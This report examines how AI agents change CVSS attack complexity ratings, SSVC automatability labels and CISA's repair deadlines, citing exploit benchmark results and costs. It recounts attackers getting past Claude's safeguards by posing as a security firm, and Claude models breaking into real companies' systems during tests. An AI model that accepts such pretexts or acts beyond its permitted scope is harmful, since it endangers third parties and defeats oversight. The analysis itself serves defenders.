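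By definition, Attack Complexity describes the target. Address space randomisation is still there after the attacker buys a better tool, and the attacker still has to defeat it. A novice's ignorance doesn't raise an easy flaw to High, so an agent's skill shouldn't lower a protected flaw to Low. But this doesn't show that the rating is still useful, because there is no reason to postpone a repair when every attacker can defeat the protection.

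A protection that gives way to repeated attempts is a good test of the reply. Suppose a protection stops all but one attempt in 256, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (255/256)ⁿ

which is 63% after 256 attempts and 98% after 1,000. The example is realistic in kind. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, found that agents sometimes got past address space randomisation partly by repeated guessing.

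FIRST's definitions give conflicting answers here. The protection exists for security, and FIRST disregards the number of attempts, which suggests High complexity. But an attacker who does nothing special will sometimes succeed, which matches FIRST's description of an attack requirement. An attacker who can repeat the attempt freely can also expect to succeed eventually, which suggests Low complexity. High is the best answer because FIRST gives address space randomisation as an example of High complexity. Choosing attack requirements instead wouldn't change the score, because version 4.0 treats High complexity and Present requirements as equally severe.

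The reply still holds, but it means that High covers very different barriers. One that fails within a thousand attempts gets the same rating as a 128-bit encryption key, which nobody will ever find by guessing.

This weakness predates AI agents, since an ordinary script can repeat an attempt a thousand times for far less than a language model would cost. An agent helps by writing the exploit that the script repeats. CVSS also ignores the drawbacks of repetition for the attacker, whose failed attempts may crash the target and alert its owner.

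### What agents can do with a known flaw

Researchers can test the claim that agents supply skill cheaply by giving an agent a single known flaw and seeing whether it can produce a working exploit. ExploitGym, the largest test of this kind that requires full exploits, has 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch. To succeed, it must run code it has no permission to run, and other AI agents check that it used the intended flaw. The main test switches off standard protections and allows two hours per flaw.

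Scores have risen quickly. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, had the highest score, with 157 successes (17.5%). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which also has restricted access, had reached 48.5%, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026).

Restrictions matter less once models that anyone can download reach the same level. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (November 2026), a team of agents running on the open-weight model GLM-5.3 exploited 157 of 869 ExploitGym flaws. That matches Mythos Preview's count from six months earlier, though the agents used software built specially for the task. The timing fits *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that two slightly older open models performed like closed models released four to seven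 months before them.

Other researchers set different tasks, which makes the success rates hard to compare:

- Lee and Brumley gave agents 41 flaws in V8 with all the usual protections on. The agents also got the patch. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 steps in each.
- Shaikh (2026), in *FORGE*, used 603 flaws in open-source software, mostly web applications and libraries. Agents read the public advisories and patches, built a small application around the vulnerable package, and then attacked it.
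- In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents tried to reproduce known Linux kernel flaws. The better of two settings succeeded on 56, at about $2.50 per success. Lee and Brumley point out that success there meant crashing the kernel, which is much easier than taking control of it.

| Study | Model | Successes | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DoGNAVY-Exploit* | GLM-5.3 | 157 of 869 | $20.91 per flaw |
| Shaikh | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 409 of 603 | $1.50 per flaw |
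| Lee and Brumley | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 of 41 | $203.93 per attempt |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 120 of 898 | $34.55 per flaw |

These averages include failures, so an attacker who wants one working exploit should expect to pay more. Each success costs about $116 with GLM-5.3 (20.91 × 869 / 157) and about $1,400 with Mythos Preview, which made three attempts at each of 41 flaws. Both are far below Google's $10,000 reward, although Google also has to attract people who could sell the exploit elsewhere.

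The $1.50 that Shaikh reports buys much less. Of the 409 successes, 81 only triggered the flaw, 295 did significant damage such as stealing data, and 33 fully compromised the application. The agents were also attacking small applications they had built themselves, with no login, firewall or request limit.

Patches are especially useful to attackers, who can build exploits from a published fix before users install it. Lee (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, used GLM 5.3 to turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). The victim still had to click once. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches and, without access to the source code, gained full control of Windows from 8 of 21 kernel patches.

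AI models are changing so quickly that any single figure soon goes out of date. In an earlier Anthropic test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. A month later, Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same test.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes the largest run so far, in which agents started without known flaws and found 948 in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take over the machine. The agents built a working exploit for each. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw. That cost includes finding the flaws, so it isn't comparable with the table. The count of confirmed flaws also doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out the candidates that led nowhere. Still, kernel flaws had been the hardest part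 of ExploitGym in May, when the best model exploited only 22 of 193.

### How cheap and how widely available?

The cost of an exploit depends heavily on the software around the model, so an attacker may pay much more than the average. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) compared agent programs running the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on the same ten vulnerability-discovery tasks. OpenCode succeeded on all ten for a total of $8.58, while Cybench succeeded on five for $49.34. Cost per exploit therefore isn't a fixed property of a flaw, which is a problem for any plan to replace attack complexity with a price.

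AI providers can also block attackers from using a model's skill. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety filters off, under programmes for approved researchers. When they turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit. In 88.2% of cases, the filters stopped it before it used any tools.

That is a real obstacle for a novice with an ordinary account, but only until an open model catches up, because a provider's filters don't apply to a model that runs on the attacker's own computers. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on ExploitBench tests by Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3. Of the models Z.ai tested, only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GLM-5.3.

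Agents also do much better with the information these tests supply. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) gives them web and API targets without source code or hints. As of 25 November 2026, the best model tested, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22 of 100. Each solution takes four successive steps, so missing information is not the only reason for the low score. CVSS assumes perfect knowledge, which makes it closer to the tests that provide the details.

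The evidence supports the claim that attackers can easily get skill from AI if they can run a strong open model or get access to a restricted one. The claim applies best to open-source targets and to flaws whose details are public.

### The same flaws with protections on

The final step of the argument is that High ratings no longer separate dangerous flaws from less dangerous ones. This doesn't follow just from exploits becoming easier. If agents made protected and unprotected flaws easier to exploit by the same factor, the protected ones would still be harder to exploit.

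Wang and colleagues came closest to testing the point. They had each model retry every flaw it had exploited with protections off, this time with standard protections on. These included address space randomisation and the V8 heap sandbox, which confines the damage from corrupted memory.

| Model | Successes with protections off | Successes with protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
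| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Four weaker models combined | 38 | 0 |

Because the flaw and the model stay the same, this comparison isolates the effect of the obstacles that attack complexity describes. The protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 83% of GPT-5.5's. Across all the models, they were least effective in the kernel, where 12 of 36 exploits still worked, compared with 20 of 87 in V8 and 37 of 246 in ordinary programs. Mythos Preview, however, kept the largest share of its exploits in V8, where 17 of 38 still worked.

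The figures probably exaggerate the protections' effect. Agents don't succeed every time, so some of the exploits would have failed on a second try even without protections. In Lee and Brumley's results, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two attempts out of three on the V8 flaws it exploited at least once. If the same held in ExploitGym, repeating the attempts without protections would have produced roughly 105 successes instead of 157, and the protections would account for the fall from 105 to 45, which is still a drop of more than half.

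A single two-hour attempt may also understate what the agents can do, and an attacker who badly wants a particular target will keep going after two hours. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours with the protections off, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview kept finding exploits well past two hours.

This evidence suggests that a High complexity rating is still informative, but how much depends on the attacker's model. With protections in place, the weaker models went from some exploits to none, while Mythos Preview went from succeeding often to succeeding less often. The models tested are from spring 2026, and the rise to 48.5% on ExploitGym suggests that the gap may since have narrowed. For protections that stop half or more of the attempts, a reduction of 0.1 or 0.5 points under version 4.0 is easy to defend, but the 1.6 or 1.7 points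 under version 3.1 are harder.

In ExploitGym, agents also often ran unauthorised code through a flaw other than the one they were supposed to use. GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of its 210 successful break-ins, and Mythos Preview in 69 of 226. Usually the agent had noticed a more convenient flaw nearby. A High attack complexity rating on one flaw is little reassurance if the same program contains an easier one that nobody has scored.

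### Earlier tests and the choice of flaws

Early results varied widely, largely because researchers chose different flaws. Fang and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4 agent the descriptions of 15 publicly disclosed flaws, and it exploited 87% of them. The other language models and the commercial vulnerability scanners they tried exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). On CVE-Bench, a later set of 40 flaws in web applications, the best agents exploited only 13%. In *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), agents exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% of 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

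CVE-Genie, from 2025, was much larger. It rebuilt the original vulnerable software and reproduced 51% of 841 flaws at $2.77 each. Shaikh notes that 360 of the failures came from setup problems, limits on time and cost, or other errors. His own system later triggered 63% of the flaws in his sample that CVE-Genie had failed on, and 72% of those it had reproduced. Failure in one system is therefore weak evidence of how hard a flaw is.

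None of this directly shows whether agents have more trouble with flaws whose attack complexity is rated High. Wang and colleagues break their results down by type of software and by protection, and Lee and Brumley by type of flaw. Shaikh compares results only with the overall CVSS score and finds no relationship. Agents succeeded about equally often in every severity band, and the rank correlation between score and depth of exploitation was 0.016, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

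This test couldn't show whether CVSS reflects difficulty, because an overall score mixes difficulty with damage. A hard flaw with terrible consequences can land in the same band as an easy flaw with mild ones. Shaikh also left out flaws that corrupt memory in C and C++ programs, which address space randomisation is meant to guard against, and the small applications he tested lacked the defences of real systems. He warns that all the flaws came from one collection and may be unusually alike. Since he published the result for each flaw, anyone could match the results with the published vectors and compare High with Low attack complexity, though the missing defences would still limit what the comparison could show.

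The opposite pattern may hold in V8. Wang and colleagues found that agents did better on flaws reported by people than on those found by automated testing, and they note that the flaws people report tend to have higher severity ratings. This is probably because people report flaws with an obvious use, whereas automated testing finds many crashes that attackers can't exploit.

CVE-Bench is almost no use for comparing flaws of Low and High attack complexity, because it contains only Critical flaws. Under CVSS version 3.1, a High-complexity flaw is rated Critical only if every other metric is at its worst and the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, which gives a score of exactly 9.0. A benchmark of Critical flaws will therefore contain hardly any that scorers rated High for complexity.

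Other omissions could bias the results in either direction. Researchers need software that they can legally copy and run in a sealed environment, so they mostly use open-source programs. ExploitGym includes no flaws from Windows, iOS or Android. Some of its kernel flaws come from a Google programme that accepts only flaws someone has already exploited. These are easier than average in one respect, because they are known to be exploitable. Many of its other flaws may be impossible to exploit, and failing on one of those counts against the agent as much as failing on a hard one.

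There is even less evidence for the attack requirements metric. Wang and colleagues list race conditions among the reasons kernel flaws are hard to exploit, but they didn't test them separately. ExploitGym can turn protections on and off, but turning off a race condition would remove the flaw itself. A fair test would need to compare pairs of similar flaws, one with a race condition and one without, and count the attempts each took.

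## Automatability, and the repair deadlines that depend on it

An attacker who has an exploit still has to find vulnerable machines, get the exploit to them and make it work there. Few attacks spread widely if a person has to do this for each machine. The Automatable metric records whether software can do these steps instead. Its value doesn't affect a CVSS score, but under rules that take full effect on 7 December 2026, US government agencies use it to decide how quickly to repair a flaw. For some flaws, a change from no to yes cuts the deadline from 14 days to 3.

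### What counts as automatable

CERT/CC's *Automatable (SSVC)* defines a flaw as automatable if attackers can reliably automate the first four steps of the kill chain, a common model that divides an attack into steps. Those four are reconnaissance (finding vulnerable targets), weaponization (preparing an exploit for them), delivery (getting the exploit to them) and exploitation (triggering the flaw). Later steps, such as stealing data, don't count.

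The metric was originally called Virulence, with the values slow and rapid, and was meant to capture how fast attackers could exploit a flaw. The test for choosing between the values was already whether attackers could automate the four steps, and CERT/CC changed the name to make this clearer. The new name also fits because the metric doesn't measure speed. If agents make an already automated attack ten times faster, the value remains yes.

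CVSS has its own Automatable metric, which CERT/CC intends to be interchangeable with SSVC's, except that CVSS also allows the value Not Defined. The wording differs slightly. In CERT/CC's *Automatable (CVSS)*, the question is about attacks "across multiple targets", and the example of a yes is a "wormable" flaw, which a program can use to spread from machine to machine. An agent that breaks into a single company without help therefore fits the SSVC question better.

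To answer the question, an analyst tries to sketch how an attacker would automate each step. Working code for all four steps proves that the answer is yes, but CERT/CC also accepts a plausible argument, such as convincing pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-plain language). If any step can't plausibly be automated, the analyst can stop and answer no. The sketch has to account for defences that most networks and computers have. A no means only that the analyst couldn't find a plausible way to automate the attack at the time, so automation may still be possible.

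AI agents change what an analyst can plausibly put in the sketch. A few years ago, a step such as "adapt the exploit to whatever this target is running" would usually have needed a person. An agent can now do this at least some of the time.

CERT/CC also provides two defaults. If a flaw lets an attacker run code or commands remotely, analysts should expect to answer yes. If they know nothing about whether attackers can automate the attack, CERT/CC's *Gathering Information about Automatable* recommends yes as the safer assumption. An analyst who has studied the flaw and found no way to automate the attack answers no. This is sensible, but it makes a no depend on how well the analyst understands what attackers can do.

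### The reasons for answering no

CERT/CC lists four reasons why a step might resist automation:

- Attackers can't find the vulnerable component by searching the network.
- Weaponization may need a person's direction for each target.
- Delivery may need a channel that common network security settings block.
- Exploitation is unreliable because of protections that are on by default, such as address space randomisation.

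AI agents do little to help attackers find targets that nobody can find. A machine that ignores all traffic from outside its network stays hidden from even the most capable software searching from outside. In CERT/CC's example, only two machines expose a service, by mistake, while 2 million others are configured properly. CERT/CC doesn't count discovery as automatable in that case, and there is no obvious reason to change that for agents. The main exception is an attacker who gets inside through a different flaw and searches from there, which is a case of chaining.

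Whether delivery is blocked also depends mostly on the network. A firewall that drops a certain kind of traffic drops it whether a script or an agent sent it. An agent may search more persistently for a badly configured network, but the attack the analyst sketches has to work against ordinary defences, so a few poorly defended networks don't justify a yes.

AI can much more easily remove the need for human direction. Companies may run different versions of the same software, or set it up differently, so somebody has to adjust the exploit for each. This work is skilled but fairly routine, and the tests in the previous section suggest that agents can do much of it when they have the source code and a description of the flaw. They do worse with less information, as BB Arena's tests showed.

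An agent that replaces a person also costs money to run, while a worm can infect one more machine for almost nothing. In the *DoGNAVY-Exploit* tests, trying to exploit each flaw cost about $21. If adapting an exploit to each target cost the same, attacking 10,000 targets would cost about $209,000. The real cost could be much lower, since adapting an exploit should be easier than writing one. Automatable would be yes for both the worm and the agent, even though the worm could reach far more victims for the same money.

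Unreliable exploitation is harder to judge. The protections that make an exploit unreliable also make attack complexity High, but FIRST's definition of complexity ignores the number of attempts, while automatability depends on how reliably the exploit works. In ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview still exploited 45 flaws with standard protections on, and for flaws like those a protection is no longer a good reason to answer no. However, ExploitGym measured whether an agent could produce a working exploit, not how often that exploit would work on other machines.

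CERT/CC doesn't say how often an exploit must work to count as reliable. An exploit that works on a tenth of machines will probably fail against a particular company, but against 10,000 companies it would succeed about 1,000 times. If attackers don't mind whom they hit, a low success rate is a weak reason to rate the vulnerability as not automatable.

CERT/CC presents these reasons as examples, and there are others. In *KEVology*, Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA, points out that many browser flaws work only if the victim visits a malicious page, so attackers have to set up the page and wait. An agent might write a more convincing invitation for each victim, but the victim still has to visit the page.

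### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The best-documented attack by agents is a spying campaign that Anthropic described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got past Claude's safety measures by pretending to be a security firm testing defences, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*.

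Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself, while people supervised and stepped in at strategic points. If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team could take on roughly five to ten times as many targets. Attackers still need human direction, but it limits them much less. The campaign's thirty targets are also very few compared with a worm's. Anthropic based its estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, so it measures how much Claude did rather than how important that work was. The decisions left to people may have been the hardest to automate.

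In May 2026, Google reported the first known case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, meaning one that targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The flaw let attackers bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source system administration tool. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, but their own mistakes probably interfered with that plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google told the vendor, which has issued a patch.

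In this case, AI helped with weaponization once, before any mass attack began. Once attackers have a general exploit, they can deliver it with an ordinary script instead of using an agent for each target. AI can therefore make mass attacks more common without changing the Automatable value for a given flaw. IANS's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) similarly treats the report as evidence that AI speeds up existing work rather than creating new techniques. The failed execution also shows that attackers can have a working exploit and still lack a reliable automated attack.

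Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view based on more attacks. In November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that pair automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. If so, agents are mostly increasing the number of attacks on flaws that were already automatable. The finding also suggests that ordinary network defences still block delivery and hide targets. Persistence is more worrying for flaws whose exploits are unreliable, because repeated attempts give an exploit more chances to work.

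Accidents provide some of the clearest evidence of what agents can do without direction. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

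No attacker guided these agents to the companies they broke into, so they had to do everything from finding a system to entering it largely by themselves. That supports answering yes to Automatable for the flaws they used. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because a list of successful break-ins leaves out the systems the agents tried and failed to enter. The agents could also use any weakness they found, whereas Automatable is assessed for one particular flaw.

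Together, these cases make "a person would have to adapt this for each target" a weak reason for answering no, at least for widely used software. They don't justify answering yes when the target is hidden or the network blocks delivery.

### CISA's repair deadlines

With SSVC, an analyst turns a judgement like this into an action without arithmetic, by answering a few multiple-choice questions and looking up the combination of answers in a table. Organisations can use different questions and tables. In one common arrangement, Automatable is combined with Value Density (how much an attacker gains from a single target) to estimate how useful the flaw is to attackers. Anyone can easily check how much an answer affects the result by changing it and looking up the new combination.

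CISA used SSVC in *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding order to civilian agencies of the US federal government, issued on 10 June. Part of its reasoning was that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out. The order replaces one from 2019 on internet-accessible systems and one from 2021 that created the KEV catalogue. Agencies now have to set deadlines from four yes-or-no questions:

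- Can people outside the agency reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in KEV?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Does the attack give total control, as opposed to partial control?

The four questions give 16 combinations, and CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each. The table below pairs the combinations that differ only in Automatable. "Next upgrade" means the agency can wait for the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that attackers have already broken in.

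| In KEV | Publicly exposed | Control gained | Deadline if not automatable | Deadline if automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
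| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |

If a flaw on a public web server gives total control but isn't in KEV, the agency has 14 days to repair it when CISA labels it not automatable and 3 days when CISA labels it automatable. The label changes the outcome in six of the eight combinations of the other three answers, including all four outside KEV. When the other answers stay fixed, public exposure also changes six of eight outcomes, technical impact changes five, and KEV status changes all eight, counting an added check as a change.

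If a KEV flaw gives attackers total control but isn't automatable, and the machine isn't exposed, the agency has 14 days to repair it and doesn't have to do a check. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by Tenable, which sells software for managing vulnerabilities, wrongly says that any KEV flaw giving total control requires a repair in three days and a check, whether or not attackers can automate it.

An improvement in attackers' tools can change two SSVC answers at once, Automatable and technical impact. SSVC counts technical impact as partial if the exploit has only a low chance of giving total control. Suppose a protection makes an exploit for an exposed server fail nearly every time. An analyst could reasonably answer no for Automatable and partial for technical impact, which gives a 60-day deadline if the vulnerability isn't in KEV. If an agent finds a dependable way around the protection, the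 answers become yes and total, and the deadline drops to 3 days. The CVSS 4.0 rating for attack complexity would stay High, and in the earlier examples that rating changed the score by at most half a point.

The Automatable label does not always affect the deadline. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 October that agencies had until 29 October to deal with the PHP flaws described earlier, though the extent of successful attacks was unclear. When attackers have already exploited a flaw, the server is public and exploitation gives total control, the table gives three days and a check whether or not the flaw is automatable. For the same software on an internal machine, the deadline would be either 3 or 14 days, depending on the label.

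Such short deadlines used to be rare. Of the 1,488 flaws in KEV in mid-January 2026, Beardsley found only 16 that CISA had told agencies to fix in less than a week. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the new timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It adds that information about automatability may be incomplete or hard to verify.

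### Missing labels

Agencies have to work out for themselves which machines are exposed. CISA supplies the other answers through Vulnrichment, a programme that adds information to CVE records, and says it publishes them "for every CVE ID". These answers also reach people outside government, because the NVD has included CISA's SSVC data since June, according to ISMS.online's *The NVD Pullback Should Prompt a Resilience Approach to Vulnerability Management*.

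However, Garrity wrote in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, on the day of the directive, that only 45.8% of CVEs had SSVC answers from CISA. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which has an interest in pointing out the gap because it sells its own automatically generated answers. VulnCheck says these cover 90%. *SSVC Just Got Teeth*, from Securin, another vendor, also puts CISA's coverage at under half.

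The two claims are probably about different sets of flaws. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that CISA was starting Vulnrichment with new and recent CVEs, and Beardsley says the programme gives all of these an SSVC assessment, so most of the unlabelled flaws are likely to be older. CISA's statement would be accurate for a flaw published this week but not for the whole CVE list.

Attackers still exploit old flaws. The last 12 additions to KEV in 2025 included one flaw from 2018 and another from 2023. CISA focuses particularly on labelling flaws in KEV, so an old flaw may get its label only after somebody has exploited it. Until then, an agency has to decide for itself whether the flaw is automatable. If it follows CERT/CC's advice to assume yes when it knows nothing about a flaw, it can't wait until the next upgrade to fix it, even on an internal machine.

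Securin says the missing answers can be worked out from existing CVSS vectors. A simple rule might answer yes whenever the attack works over a network and needs neither an account nor a user's help. A computer could apply it to hundreds of thousands of flaws in minutes. But every disagreement about user interaction would then carry over into the deadlines. The rule's answers also wouldn't change as agents improved, because the metrics it relies on describe the target.

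### Exploited flaws that are "not automatable"

Tenable analysed CISA's labels for more than 154,000 CVEs and concluded that 61% of actively exploited flaws "cannot be automated". It infers that most real attacks are targeted, and warns that a team that repairs only automatable flaws will miss most active threats.

That warning is fair, but the label means only that an analyst or a rule didn't identify a plausible way to automate the attack. Attackers may still be able to automate it. Some of the 61% probably do need a person for each victim, but others may have labels that were wrong from the start or have since become wrong, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

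Beardsley's figures for KEV suggest that the labels are not far wrong. Of 1,488 flaws, he counted only 483 (32%) that attackers can exploit over a network, without an account or a user's help, and with a High impact on integrity. Tenable's figure implies that 39% of exploited flaws are labelled automatable. The criteria differ, but both counts exclude well over half of exploited flaws from the group that attackers can most easily use at will.

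The label also carries more information than the 61% suggests. Tenable reports that taking a machine off the public internet can move 76.7% of CVEs into the group that can wait for the next upgrade. Only flaws that are outside KEV and labelled not automatable can be in that group, so at least 76.7% of CVEs must have a no, and at most 23.3% a yes. Among exploited flaws, the share with a yes is 39%. If both percentages cover the same set of labels, a flaw labelled automatable is at least twice as likely to have been exploited as one that isn't:

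(39 / 23.3) / (61 / 76.7) ≈ 2.1

Part of this difference may be circular. Once attackers have used a flaw on thousands of machines, an analyst can readily infer that exploiting it can be automated. If CISA assigned many of the labels after the attacks, the ratio overstates how well a label predicts attacks.

The directive protects agencies against the mistake that Tenable warns about, since every flaw in KEV has a deadline of 14 days or less, whatever its label. But before CISA adds a flaw to KEV, an outdated label of "not automatable" could give an agency 14 days to repair an exposed server that attackers are already breaking into. Wiley Rein makes the related complaint that the guidance doesn't deal with attacks that begin before a flaw reaches KEV.

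Tenable also counts over 4,400 flaws that are automatable, give total control and have public exploit code, but aren't in KEV. It says they would move to the fastest deadline if CISA confirmed an attack. This would cut the deadline for an internal machine from 60 days to 3. The agency already has only 3 days to fix an exposed machine, so the KEV listing would just add the check.

### Are old labels being revised?

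InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* explains that repair deadlines change when a flaw's automatable status changes, a machine becomes exposed, or a flaw enters KEV. But someone has to update the status first. CERT/CC tells analysts to record their best understanding at the time, and sets no date for reviewing it.

There is little public evidence that CISA is systematically rechecking old labels. Checking 154,000 labels at five minutes each would take one person about seven years, and the programme also has to label around 100,000 new CVEs from 2026.

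A more selective review would be practical if the labels recorded why the answer was no. A flaw labeled "no" because it needed human direction for each target in 2024 deserves another look now, but one on machines that nobody can reach from outside probably doesn't. The sample record that Garrity prints gives only "NO" for Automatable, once from CISA and once from VulnCheck, so a reviewer can't tell from the record alone which kind of flaw it is.

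Recording the reason would take little extra work, because the analyst has already identified a step that fails. The record might be incomplete, since CERT/CC lets analysts stop at the first failure, and an agent that overcomes the recorded obstacle might still run into another that the analyst never reached. But it would reduce the number of labels to check, and CISA could begin with vulnerabilities in exposed software that give an attacker total control, where a change of label shortens the deadline from 14 days to 3.

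### If nearly every answer becomes yes

*Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) sets the rules for cloud providers in FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence that proves otherwise. This rule becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP (2026) says the rule goes further than CISA's directive requires.

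The case for presuming a yes is that an analyst who underestimates agents may otherwise answer no and leave an internal flaw unrepaired until the next major upgrade, which could be years away. If the yes is wrong, somebody only repairs the flaw sooner than necessary. The rule also avoids out-of-date labels, because nobody has to notice that agents have improved.

But if agencies applied the same rule to everything, the table's "not automatable" column would disappear, and with it the option of waiting for the next upgrade. In CISA's trial at one large agency, over 60% of cases qualified for that option and only 1% fell into the three-day group, according to Tenable. (A case is one flaw on one machine.) An agency with 100,000 such cases would have to repair more than 60,000 of them within 60 days, or about 1,000 a day. The real effort would be smaller, since one update often repairs several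 flaws, and other agencies may have a different mix of cases. Even so, organisations already struggle with a much shorter list. Tenable cites Verizon's finding that they fully repaired only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median repair took 43 days.

If Automatable were always yes, the table would still give deadlines of 60, 14 or 3 days, depending on exposure, KEV status and impact. Taking a machine off the public internet would still give an agency more time for the repair, but the agency could no longer put it off indefinitely.

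FedRAMP's assumption is workable because providers also have to judge whether each flaw is likely to be exploitable in their own service, and FedRAMP expects that most flaws found by scanners won't be. Providers can also reduce the danger before fully repairing a flaw, for example by blocking the traffic that triggers it. CISA's table has no separate question about whether an attack would work in a particular setup, so an agency that assumed yes for every flaw would lose more of its ability to set priorities than a cloud provider does.

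A universal yes would also group flaws that a worm can use with flaws that an agent has to work on separately for each victim. A worm could reach every exposed machine within hours, while the agent's progress would depend on the attacker's budget and how often its exploits work. CERT/CC could separate them by splitting yes into two values, one for attacks that a fixed script can repeat and one for attacks that need an agent to adapt them. CISA could then keep the shortest deadlines for the flaws most likely to cause mass attacks. As agents become cheaper, the gap between the two values would shrink, and CISA could change the deadlines in its table without relabelling every flaw.

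## Scoring one flaw when an agent can combine several

An attacker who can't reach a flaw directly may reach it through another one. Scorers normally rate each flaw by itself, so a list of CVSS scores doesn't show which flaws can be combined. If AI agents make combinations easier to find, separate scores become a worse guide to what an attacker could achieve.

### Chains in CVSS and SSVC

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) lets an analyst score a chain of flaws as a whole, although chaining is "not a formal metric". The analyst has to identify each flaw in the chain and should list the separate scores next to the combined one. The combined score uses the least restrictive values of the attack metrics and the most severe values of the impact metrics.

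FIRST's example has two flaws. The entry flaw lets a remote attacker with no account run code on a machine, but it requires passive user interaction and does limited damage. The inner flaw gives full control of the machine, but only to somebody who already has an account there. An attacker can use the entry flaw to get that access. The scores below use the same procedure as Heartbleed's.

| | Attack vector | Privileges required | User interaction | Damage to the vulnerable system | Score |
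|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry flaw | Network | None | Passive | Low | 5.3 (Medium) |
| Inner flaw | Local | Low | None | High | 8.5 (High) |
| Chain | Network | None | Passive | High | 8.7 (High) |

The chain scores only 0.2 more than the inner flaw, which a team would repair early anyway. The entry flaw's score of 5.3 is misleading because it doesn't reflect that the flaw can help an attacker take full control from the internet. If the entry flaw required no user interaction, it would score 6.9 and the chain 9.3, so a Medium and a High flaw would make a Critical chain.

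The rule of taking the least restrictive values works only if the entry flaw supplies everything the inner flaw needs. Suppose the inner flaw also required a user to click something. The rule would remove that condition and give 9.3, but the attack would still need the click, so the right score would be 8.6. An analyst has to check whether the entry flaw meets each of the inner flaw's conditions.

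It is also unclear who "the analyst" should be when the two flaws are in different companies' products. Each vendor scores its own flaws and may not know that a customer runs both products on the same network. The customer knows this but may not know that an attacker can combine the flaws.

In SSVC, chaining can change the answer for Automatable. Suppose a flaw is in a database server that companies normally keep off the internet. Attackers can't find such servers by scanning, so the answer is no. Now suppose a flaw in a widely exposed program is automatable and reliably leads to the database server. CERT/CC says this automates the reconnaissance, but the answer becomes yes only if attackers can also automate the remaining steps.

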